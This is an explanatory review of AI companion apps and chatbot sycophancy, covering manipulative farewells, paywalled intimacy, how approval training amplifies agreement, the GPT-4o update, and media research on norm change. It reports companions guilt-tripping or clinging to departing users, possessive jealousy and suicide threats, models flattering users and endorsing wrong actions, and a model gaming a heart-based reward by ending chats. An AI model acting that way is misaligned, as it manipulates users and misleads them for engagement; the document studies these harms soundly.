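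Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, in which the companion said it had one more thing to tell them. Anger explained part of the extra messages for every tactic, but not the extra time, which fits short, cross replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were going, and in over 40 percent the person was polite about it, even to a companion that had just described grabbing them by the arm. De Freitas's 2026 summary of the research, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that the curiosity effect weakens when people perceive an intent to manipulate.

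Three of the tactics clearly raised the wish to quit, and two did not. The hint held people longest without making them keener to quit, yet the apps used it in only 16 percent of their manipulative replies. More than half of those replies relied on tactics that hold people less well and annoy them more. This counts against the idea that the companies had carefully optimised their farewells, since they would then have used the hint nearly every time. However, attached users may react differently from paid strangers, and the researchers measured an intention to quit, not actual quitting.

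The experiment also had a result that fits poorly with the view that such conduct becomes normal. Some participants discussed the farewells on Reddit, where they called the companion clingy and possessive and compared it to bad friends and abusive former partners. They were judging it by a standard they already held for people. Repeated exposure might weaken that standard, but a first encounter seems just as likely to remind people of it.

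### Intimacy behind a paywall

Companies can make closeness something users earn or pay for. Ani's users earned points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes, and progressed through levels that unlocked more explicit content, according to Conger. Euronews (2025) described an "affection system" in which the user's choices affect whether Ani blushes or sends a heart. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reported that the companions launched as a benefit of the paid SuperGrok subscription. Point systems like Ani's cannot emerge from a model by accident, as a habit of speech can, because somebody has to write the code that awards the points.

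Payment rules can also turn other behaviours into revenue. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that blocked her when they argued, and she had to win it back. Her app allowed a limited number of free messages a day, and quarrels used them up quickly, so she had to pay for more. A quarrelsome character and a daily limit would be enough to produce this effect, even if nobody designed the quarrels to make money. A company that watched only its sales figures might never learn why they rose.

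Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning that they use people's impulse to build and look after relationships to benefit the product at the user's expense. The definition covers much of what their participants described, but the researchers often had to infer whether a behaviour served the product, because they interviewed users and not the people who built the apps.

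### Who wrote the behaviour

There is strong evidence that companies deliberately designed Ani's jealousy, points and levels, message limits and the text on buttons. For instance, 404 Media reported that an app called Cute AI asks users who want to leave to choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The evidence is much weaker for most of what companions say in conversation. De Freitas and colleagues say it is an open question whether the manipulative farewells come from the companies' prompts, from optimisation during training or from side effects of training.

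Models can learn such behaviour without anyone asking for it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing search chatbot insisted to a journalist that he did not love his wife and was in love with the chatbot. Microsoft had no obvious reason to want this. Knox and colleagues suggest that jealous behaviour could come from the training data, which presumably includes many jealous lovers from novels, films and online forums. The man whose companion expressed fear that he would stop talking to it was using ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not market as a girlfriend. That behaviour seems more likely to have come from his own instructions or the model's imitation of fiction than from a company script.

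Other behaviour comes from users who design characters. The most alarming case in Chen and Hiniker's study was a Character.AI companion that insulted a young woman, told her to change her dress, and threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. Another user had based the companion on a mentally ill character from a book the woman had not read.

The farewell rates for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI partly reflect which characters users had made or made popular, because the researchers picked popular characters at random. Replika offers a single companion, so its 31 percent is better evidence of what a company's own product does by default. These farewells also came after only four exchanges, before the user could have taught the companion much.

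Joshi and colleagues point out that differences between platforms suggest design choices, even where no designer intended a particular reply. The audit supports this, but the differences do not closely match the apps' business models. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, which rewards time in the app, yet they had the two highest rates of the five and also the lowest. The audit does show that a companion app can let users leave, as Flourish did. Flourish was the only one of the six without paid extras, but it was also the only one built for wellness, so the audit cannot show which of these mattered.

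So a company may be able to reduce a behaviour it did not write, and that is enough to give it leverage if it can find the cause.

Defenders of these products object that users ask for the scripts. People have to choose to talk to Character.AI's "possessive boyfriend" character. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was drawn to the app Kindroid because it made explicit images that Replika and Nomi would not. Alex Cardinell, the founder of Nomi AI, told Conger that many of its users are divorced or widowed and that a companion can be a safer outlet than meeting someone in person.

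This probably explains why the scripts sell, but not who can change them. Carlos asked Ani to stop being intimate, and it raged at him. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion she disliked it steering every topic toward sex. They argued, and the companion kept doing it. People may also choose differently in the moment than they would on reflection. Knox and colleagues compare satisfying the immediate desire to handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit.

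Demand limits how a company can use its control, as protests by Replika users showed in 2023. A company that removed jealousy or romance from its companions would risk losing the customers who came for those behaviours.

### The norms these behaviours imply

If companions serve as models for human relationships, the scripts should pull users' expectations in particular directions. The directions are not all consistent. A companion that is free at any hour implies that friends have no lives of their own, while one that begs for reassurance implies that a partner's needs come first. Which lesson a user learns, if any, may depend on the product. Stated as predictions about regular users, compared with similar people who don't use companions, the implied norms are:

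- **Instant reply.** Users will find a friend's delay of several hours ruder.
- **No competing needs.** Users will be less patient with a friend who is busy, or who wants to talk about troubles of their own.
- **Perfect memory.** Users will more often take a forgotten detail as a sign that a friend doesn't care.
- **Fast intimacy.** Users will expect confidences and declarations of love earlier in a relationship.
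- **Guilt on leaving.** Users will feel that ending a conversation calls for an apology, and will expect one from others.
- **Jealousy as love.** Users will put up with more possessiveness from a partner, or show more of it themselves.

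## How training for approval produces agreeable machines

A company can make a chatbot agreeable by training it on which replies people like, without scripting what it says. In theory, this training can make a model almost always give the kind of reply that raters only mildly prefer.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her manager criticised her in a meeting. The chatbot drafts an agreeable reply saying the manager was out of line and a frank reply asking whether any of the criticism was fair. The company shows both to raters, who may be hired workers or its own users, and 60 percent choose the agreeable reply.

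The company then fits a reward model, a second model that gives every reply a score, *r*. It adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices through this formula:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = sigmoid(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. For the agreeable reply to win 60 percent of the time, its score must be higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, which is 0.405.

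Finally, the company tunes the chatbot to produce replies that score well. The chatbot might otherwise drift into strange text that happens to score highly, so the company subtracts a penalty, scaled by a number called beta, for moving away from the starting model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which uses the letter tau for beta, gives the exact solution. The tuned model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to the starting probability times exp(*r* / beta). Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(difference in *r* / beta). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a shortcut that skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal result.

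If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply and beta is 0.1, the new odds are exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1. The chatbot now sides with the woman 98 percent of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the frank reply. At a beta of 1, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, matching the raters' split. A small beta exaggerates even slight preferences. At 0.1, a 52/48 split becomes 69/31.

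This calculation simplifies the real process. It assumes that the reward model matches the raters perfectly and that tuning reaches the exact optimum, and the beta of 0.1 is only an illustration. It also treats agreeableness as the only difference between the replies, whereas real raters also care about accuracy and tone, and companies usually combine several rewards. The formula gives the same result, an agreeable reply for nearly everyone, whether a population leans slightly toward agreement or is split between 60 percent who always want it and 40 percent who never do.

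Raters do not always reward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that light tuning makes a model more likely to endorse users' false beliefs if endorsements score higher on average than corrections. The researchers tested how often this condition holds, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers picked the best-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

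Raters probably have the most reason to reward a correction on factual questions, because they can look up the answer, which they cannot do when the question is whether a stranger's manager was unfair. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message rates the reply. Users who press a thumbs-up button are rating replies to their own messages, but hired raters usually are not.

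Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models for sycophancy after each stage of training: raw text, then example answers, then preferences. On a test of flattering advice, scores were 41 to 53 percent after the raw text and 74 to 84 percent after the example answers. Preference training then moved them by at most four points. Across three tests and three models, it raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

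These were research models, not products tuned on their own users' reactions, so the effect in a companion app could be larger. Example answers written by older models may also pass on those models' agreeableness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on answers "written by humans or existing models". But if Yang and colleagues are right, much of the agreeableness comes from which examples a company chooses, and less from what users prefer. That would weaken the claim that user approval drives the behaviour, but it would also mean the company has more control over it.

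### Ratings, session length and retention

Companies usually care most about retention, but measuring it takes days or weeks, so they train chatbots on signals they can collect sooner, such as ratings of single replies or conversation length. Chatbots trained on different signals can behave quite differently.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta that used a form of user rating, the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on real users.

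The most strongly tuned version received 28 percent more hearts than the version without the new reward, though only about one reply in a thousand got a heart to begin with. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16 percent, and its tone became, in the researchers' words, "more positive and bubbly". The researchers measured tone, not agreement, so this is only indirect evidence about sycophancy.

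The tuned chatbot also started saying goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat, so the model learned to end chats. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Some companion apps do the opposite and resist a user's goodbye, which would make more sense if their owners were rewarding long sessions.

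At least one companion app has trained for long sessions. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described work at Chai Research, the company behind the app Chai. Their chatbot drafted several replies, usually four, and the app sent the one that a reward model scored highest. In a thirty-day test on new users, they compared three reward models with having none:

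| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at getting users to return. A company that cares about retention therefore has some reason not to prolong chats as much as possible. Chai later had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. That fits this result but may be a coincidence. The chatbot in the experiment was also tiny by current standards.

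Ratings can reward behaviour that is bad for users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's study of conversations with its chatbot Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might undermine their judgement. The ratings covered whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, released over 24 and 25 April 2025, is the best-documented case of approval training going wrong. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

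The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the formula, the company had changed *r*, and the new scores favoured agreement more.

Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

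*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions on users. The winning version, which employees called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. User approval therefore shaped this model both as a reward during training and as the test for choosing among finished versions.

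OpenAI's most vocal users complained about the flattery as soon as everyone had HH. People may like being told they are right in a particular conversation and still dislike a chatbot that says it to everyone. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered the restored version too sycophantic as well.

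### An experiment on what flattery does

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people reward chatbots for siding with them, and that the chatbots' agreement affects how they treat others. The researchers first gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 descriptions of harmful or dishonest actions. They then counted how often the models endorsed what the person had done or planned to do.

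The main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* puts the models 38 to 55 points higher, based on the paper's chart. The rate also leaves out replies that took no explicit side, which made up most of the typical model's replies to the advice requests.

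The models sided with the writer on 51 percent of the Reddit posts. The human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen posts where the forum's verdict went against the writer. The Decoder reports rates from 18 percent for Gemini to 79 percent for Qwen, so companies were able to build models that agreed much less often.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effects. Studies 2a and 2b each had about 800 participants, who imagined being at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Study 2a also varied the reply's tone (warm or neutral), and study 2b varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In study 3, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat. The study's sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading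 commercial models did.

The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on a scale from 1 to 7, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 (live chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
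| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, changing one's own behaviour or otherwise taking responsibility. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read flattery. The effects on judgement didn't depend on a warm tone or on whether participants thought they were reading a person's words.

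Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so people "preferred" the sycophantic model only in that they rated it higher on average, not that they chose it over the other. The effects on judgement were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic setting, where willingness to repair fell by about 10 percent. The studies also had no neutral reply and no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people more willing to apologise. Many articles still quote a 2025 preprint of the work, which has older figures (a 50 percent gap, two experiments and 1,604 participants).

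In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 comment in *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparison. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng as arguing that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where humans flatter each other too. Meng also warned that less sycophantic models might seem less empathetic and be harder to use.

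Cheng and colleagues replied, in a paper with the same title, that the right comparison depends on the role people give the AI. They had compared it with outsiders who had no stake in the conflict, because people often treat AI as a neutral adviser. A second comparison, with paid online workers, gave similar results. The researchers left open whether friends would have differed more or less from the models.

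The most important comparison for AI companions is with friends. If the woman's old friend would also have said that the manager was out of line, the chatbot's agreement gives her no new standard to hold friends to. These experiments show that flattery makes people less ready to apologise, which could affect how they treat others, but they do not show that it changes what people expect of friends.

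### Reasons to flatter less

Companies have commercial reasons to limit sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investments and gifts. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers also sent the participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward greater sycophancy over time.

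This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results. They compared agreement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. People may like a lot of agreement but not an unlimited amount. If so, a company that trained its chatbot for approval would stop at some intermediate level of agreement. That level could still be well above what an honest outsider would offer, and it may be higher for someone discussing a quarrel than for someone choosing an investment.

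OpenAI has faced pressure to make ChatGPT both less and more agreeable. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, validated users less, and some found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said sycophancy was deliberately introduced through training on human feedback after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

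The optimisation premise probably holds more strongly for companion apps than for general assistants. People use assistants for code, sums and medical questions, where a flattering mistake can harm them and lead them to switch. Companion users mainly want companionship, and may never find out that the app was wrong about, for example, their manager. Chai's experiments and Meta's gains in companionship support this view, but the evidence is thin because the main studies of sycophancy test general models.

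The newest measurements suggest that companies have reduced the crudest sycophancy but not the subtler kind. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports sycophancy rates at or near zero for recent models on older tests, though from very small samples. Progress has also been uneven. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini models, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 to 1.83 and then fell to 1.48.

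*FIGS* (September 2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models failed between 26 percent (Grok 4.6) and 64 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios. Because 94 percent of these failures came after the first reply, single-question tests would miss most of them.

An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight models less sycophantic, but it also made them colder in scenarios where the user deserved support. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in those scenarios rose from 1 to 16 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 6 to 42 percent. A company that tells its chatbot to flatter less may therefore lose users who wanted sympathy and had done nothing wrong.

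## Fictional characters used to change norms on purpose

Most users know that their AI companion is not a person, which is one reason to doubt the premise that they take synthetic peers as models or as evidence of what is normal. But soap opera audiences also know that the characters are invented, and since the 1970s producers have written some of those characters to change how audiences live. Researchers have tested several of these programmes in field experiments, which makes them the best precedent for the claim that an artificial person can change a norm. Some of the programmes worked, but their audiences often listened together or knew that their neighbours were listening, whereas companion users mostly talk alone.

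### How people learn from characters

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the best-known account of how characters change behaviour. His *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* (2001) describes four steps. Suppose a viewer watches a character confront a close friend about the friend's heavy drinking. She first has to notice the conversation, and people pay more attention to conduct that looks attractive or useful. She then has to remember it, often as a general rule, such as that good friends speak up. She also has to be able to do the same, which may take practice. Finally, she needs a reason to do it. She may have one if the conversation went well for the character, if similar ones have gone well for her, or if she would think better of herself afterwards. People therefore learn many behaviours from characters without ever adopting them.

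Bandura also stressed that one character can show the same behaviour to countless people at once. People see only a small part of society for themselves and rely on the media for much of their picture of the rest, so heavy viewers may come to think that people in general behave like people on television. Viewers would then take characters as evidence of what is normal as well as models to copy. Bandura acknowledged, however, that researchers had disputed the early studies of heavy viewing, which only correlated beliefs with hours of viewing.

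Bandura's theory implies that a user who copied a companion's patient listening would become a better listener herself. The argument about companions assumes instead that she would demand patience from her friends. The theory allows for that too, because people can learn standards for judging conduct from the models they observe, but it doesn't predict which effect would be larger. Characters in a drama are also persuasive partly because the audience sees what happens to them when they behave in a certain way, whereas a companion has no life in which its patience could have good or bad consequences.

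Miguel Sabido, a Mexican television executive, turned Bandura's ideas into a method for writing soap operas. Positive characters already behave as the producers want, negative characters do the opposite, and transitional characters gradually change from one to the other. The Communication Initiative's *Sabido Methodology* stresses that the audience must see the characters rewarded or punished. The training guide *Soap Operas for Social Change to Prevent HIV/AIDS* (Barker and Sabido, 2005) describes *Twende na Wakati*, a Tanzanian radio serial in which Mkwaju, a married truck driver with girlfriends along his route, develops AIDS and dies. His wife, Tunu, is submissive at first, then starts a vegetable business and gains the confidence to leave him. Sabido advised writers to give only about 30 percent of a serial to its social message, because without entertainment there would be no audience.

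Supporters of the method report very large effects. Sabido's *Ven Conmigo* (1975) followed adults in a literacy class. In a talk printed in The Psychologist as *Social cognitive theory goes global* (2009), Bandura said that enrolment in Mexico's literacy programme rose from 90,000 in the year before the series to about a million in the year it ran. Another account, *The theory heard around the world*, puts the second figure at nine times the first. Neither account has a comparison group, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. But 25,000 people came for free literacy booklets the day after an episode mentioned the place that gave them out, which is hard to explain any other way.

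The Tanzanian evidence is better. Most of the country could hear *Twende na Wakati* from July 1993, but the station in Dodoma ran other programmes until September 1995. In the first year, condom distribution rose by 153 percent in the areas with the serial and by 16 percent around Dodoma, according to Barker and Sabido. The gap is large, but it depends on a single comparison region that was more urban than the rest of the country.

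These serials also show how little it can matter that a character is invented. Bandura quoted a letter from a woman who compared Taru, the heroine of an Indian drama, to an elder sister. "There are moments when I feel that Taru is directly talking to me," she wrote, though she presumably knew that Taru did not exist. A companion does talk directly to its users, so they may draw the same kind of encouragement from it even if they know it is artificial.

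### Television that changed families by accident

Some of the most persuasive evidence comes from programmes that were not made as campaigns. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) studied Brazil, where families in soap operas were much smaller than real ones. Of the leading female characters aged up to 50 in 115 serials, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. Globo, the network that made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas, reached different parts of the country in different years, so the researchers could compare areas that had just received its signal with areas that did not yet have it.

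Using census data for 1970 to 1991, La Ferrara and colleagues found that women in areas with Globo were about 5 percent less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. Because television also carries news and advertising, the researchers looked for evidence that the serials' characters had influenced viewers. In about a third of areas with Globo, the 20 most popular baby names included that of a leading character from the year's serials, compared with under a tenth of areas without Globo.

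In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) followed people in rural India for three years, during which some villages got cable television. Where cable arrived, women became less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and less likely to prefer sons. More girls enrolled in school, and women spaced their children further apart. Jensen and Oster compare some of these effects to the difference associated with five years of education. Those effects are very large after only a year or two of cable, and only 21 villages got it during the study. Some women may have learned from television what to tell an interviewer, though even that would mean their idea of what was acceptable to say had changed.

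The characters in Brazil's soap operas had small families without arguing for them, just as a companion answers within seconds without arguing that people should. But Globo's writers do not seem to have been trying to lower the birth rate, so the study shows influence rather than leverage. Sabido's employer, Televisa, did make serials to promote family planning, and Mexico's population growth rate fell by 34 percent between 1977 and 1986. An American aid official called the serials the most powerful single contribution to this success, but nobody compared Mexicans who watched them with similar people who could not.

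### Campaigns with weaker evidence

The most famous American example is the designated driver, the person who agrees not to drink so they can drive the others home. In 1988 the Harvard School of Public Health began asking Hollywood writers to work the idea into their scripts, and over four seasons more than 160 prime-time episodes dealt with drinking and driving. Alcohol-related traffic deaths fell by about a quarter between 1988 and 1992. But the episodes aired nationwide, so there was no comparison group. Every state had also raised its drinking age to 21 by 1988, and many were toughening their drunk-driving laws. The campaign probably made the phrase familiar, but it is much less clear whether it saved lives. Ditter and colleagues reviewed research on designated-driver campaigns in 2005 and found too little of it to reach a conclusion.

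The dispute over the MTV series *16 and Pregnant* shows that a comparison group does not always settle whether a programme changed behaviour. The series, which began in 2009, followed real teenagers rather than fictional characters, but they served as negative models. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine compared areas where MTV had been more and less popular before the series started. They concluded in 2015 that it had reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent over the following year and a half. David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner then reanalysed the data and found that birth rates in these areas had followed different trends before the series began. Once they allowed for this, the evidence for an effect was no longer reliable. The Brazilian and Indian studies also assume that areas with and without the new channels would otherwise have followed similar trends. Jensen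 and Oster argue that earlier trends do not explain their results.

Writers also cannot be sure that viewers will admire the right character. Norman Lear created Archie Bunker, the bigoted father in the 1970s sitcom *All in the Family*, to be laughed at. According to Cinema Scholars' *The Societal Reception of ALL IN THE FAMILY*, the psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach were responding to a survey by the network CBS, which had reported that most people enjoyed the show and took no offence. In their 1974 study of viewers in the United States and Canada, they found that prejudiced viewers enjoyed it too, but for a different reason. As Longreads retells the study, most of these viewers missed the satire, thought Archie won the arguments, and saw nothing wrong with his slurs.

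Vidmar and Rokeach's study shows that writers have more control over what a character says than over what viewers take from it. It does not show that Archie made anyone more prejudiced, since viewers already had their prejudices when they watched. Companies probably also have more control over what a companion says than over how users interpret it. A user might take a companion's patience as a standard for her friends, or as proof that the companion is only a machine. Unlike a sitcom, a companion can respond when a user misreads it, although a sycophantic one might well agree with the misreading.

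Average effects across programmes are modest. In a 2019 meta-analysis of dramas that promoted safer sex among young people, Orozco-Olvera, Shen and Cluver found small improvements in behaviour, larger ones in knowledge and no clear effect on attitudes.

### Norms and beliefs in Rwanda

People's behaviour can change without their attitudes changing if they act on what they think others find acceptable. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) measured personal beliefs and perceived norms separately in an experiment testing *Musekeweya* (*New Dawn*), a radio soap opera first broadcast ten years after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. It told of two fictional communities with a history like that of the Hutu and Tutsi. Its heroes were a couple from opposite sides who started a youth coalition for peace.

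Paluck sorted 12 communities into similar pairs and randomly assigned one in each pair to hear *New Dawn* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Forty adults in each community, 480 in all, met once a month for a year and listened to four 20-minute episodes at each meeting.

The programme's explicit lessons had almost no effect. *New Dawn* listeners were no more likely than the health group to believe that mass violence builds gradually, or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover, the opposite of what the programme taught. Paluck suggests that people resist messages about things they have lived through. One participant said the violence had fallen on them "like a sudden rain".

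Yet the same listeners became more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, that they should talk about trauma, and that it is not naive to trust. They also became less likely to say they would tell their children to marry within their own group. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of giving that advice, a year of *New Dawn* lowered the chance to about 40 percent. Listeners were still no more convinced than the health group that intermarriage brings peace.

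Their behaviour changed too. At the end of the year, Paluck gave each community a stereo and watched people decide how to share it, during a party where they believed they were off the record. In the health groups, someone usually proposed handing it to the local authority and the others agreed. The six *New Dawn* groups raised seven objections or alternatives in total, compared with one across the six health groups.

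Paluck concluded that the programme had changed perceived norms but not personal beliefs. If so, invented characters can do much of what the standing premise requires of companions. But in most of the questions about norms, Paluck asked participants what they would do or thought people should do, not what they believed about the rest of the group, as Bicchieri's definition requires. The most direct question about other people was whether there was mistrust in the community, and *New Dawn* did not change the answers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that fiction changed what listeners would endorse and how they behaved in a group, but weaker evidence that it changed their beliefs about their neighbours.

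### Why a shared audience matters

Everyone in Paluck's experiment listened in a group, as Rwandans often do. Paluck suspected that this mattered, because people who listen together learn that the others have heard the message and see how they react. This can create common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge helps change norms by changing what people expect of each other. A villager who privately thinks that wife-beating is wrong may say nothing if she doubts that her neighbours would support her. If they have all heard the same broadcast, and know that she has too, she has more reason to expect support.

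Eric Arias tested this in 2013 in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican village of about 2,500 people, with a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who becomes violent. Hills kept the village loudspeaker from reaching every house. In the area it did not reach, Arias gave randomly chosen households the soap opera on CD and let them think that few others, if any, were getting it. The other households there did not hear the soap opera. In the area the loudspeaker did reach, everyone could hear the broadcast, and Arias invited randomly chosen households to listen to it together in a cafeteria. Interviewers questioned 340 people over the next few days.

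The CD had no detectable effect. Compared with people who had received it, those invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife, and 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a support group. They also believed more strongly that the community saw violence against women as a serious problem, a large effect of 0.65 standard deviations. They were more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent, perhaps because they had realised how common the violence was.

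The CD failed even though its script told listeners what other people thought. It said that the citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong, rather than just that beating women is wrong. Hearing this alone at home was apparently not enough. Among people who heard the loudspeaker without an invitation, perceptions changed, but the evidence that actions changed was weaker. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, so many of the others may have been affected by knowing the meeting was taking place.

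The study covered only one village, and the hills determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so exposure was not random. Arias found similar households inside and outside the loudspeaker's range, but they may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Some people may also have told the interviewers what they thought their neighbours wanted to hear. This is less of a problem than usual in a study of norms, since it would mean that their idea of what the neighbours wanted had changed.

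There is also a theoretical reason to expect public messages to count for more. In a model published by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in 2002, each person wants her behaviour to suit the facts and also to match what others do. The importance of matching others is a number, *r*, between 0 and 1. Suppose she has two equally reliable pieces of information, one that only she has received and one that everybody has. The weight she gives the public one is then:

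1 / (2 − *r*)

If she doesn't care about matching others, *r* is 0 and she gives each piece of information half the weight. If *r* is 0.8, she gives the public piece 83 percent and the private piece 17 percent, because the public one also helps her predict what everyone else will do. A private message then has a fifth of the weight of an equally reliable broadcast. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023) extend the model to social change and describe public information as playing a coordinating role.

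People sometimes create common knowledge for themselves. In 1996, villagers in Lutsaan, India, were following a radio soap opera whose heroine killed herself after her husband abused her over her dowry. In response, 184 of them signed or thumbprinted a poster-sized letter to the broadcaster condemning dowry (Singhal, 2007, *Popular Media and Social Change*). A villager considering whether to refuse a dowry could then see who else had signed.

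A much larger experiment in Nigeria found no extra effect from social messages. In *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera tested *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young people and HIV. J-PAL's *MTV Shuga* reports a sample of 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 at 80 screening locations. Eight months later, those who had seen the drama were twice as likely as the others to get tested for HIV, and the women among them had fewer sexually transmitted infections. Varying the social messages viewers received or the people they watched with made no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the drama had influenced viewers mainly as individuals.

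The two results may be compatible. A person can get an HIV test without anyone else's approval, but someone who confronts a violent neighbour needs to know that others will take her side. The Nigerian viewers also watched the drama at organised screenings, so even those who got no extra social messages knew that other people had seen it.

### From shared stories to private conversations

Companions are more like Arias's CD than his loudspeaker, because each user has her own conversation and cannot tell what other people's companions say. Many users could come to want faster replies while each assumed that nobody else's expectations had changed. The Nigerian experiment suggests that companions would affect decisions people can make alone, such as whether to see a doctor or leave a partner, more than manners that depend on what others expect.

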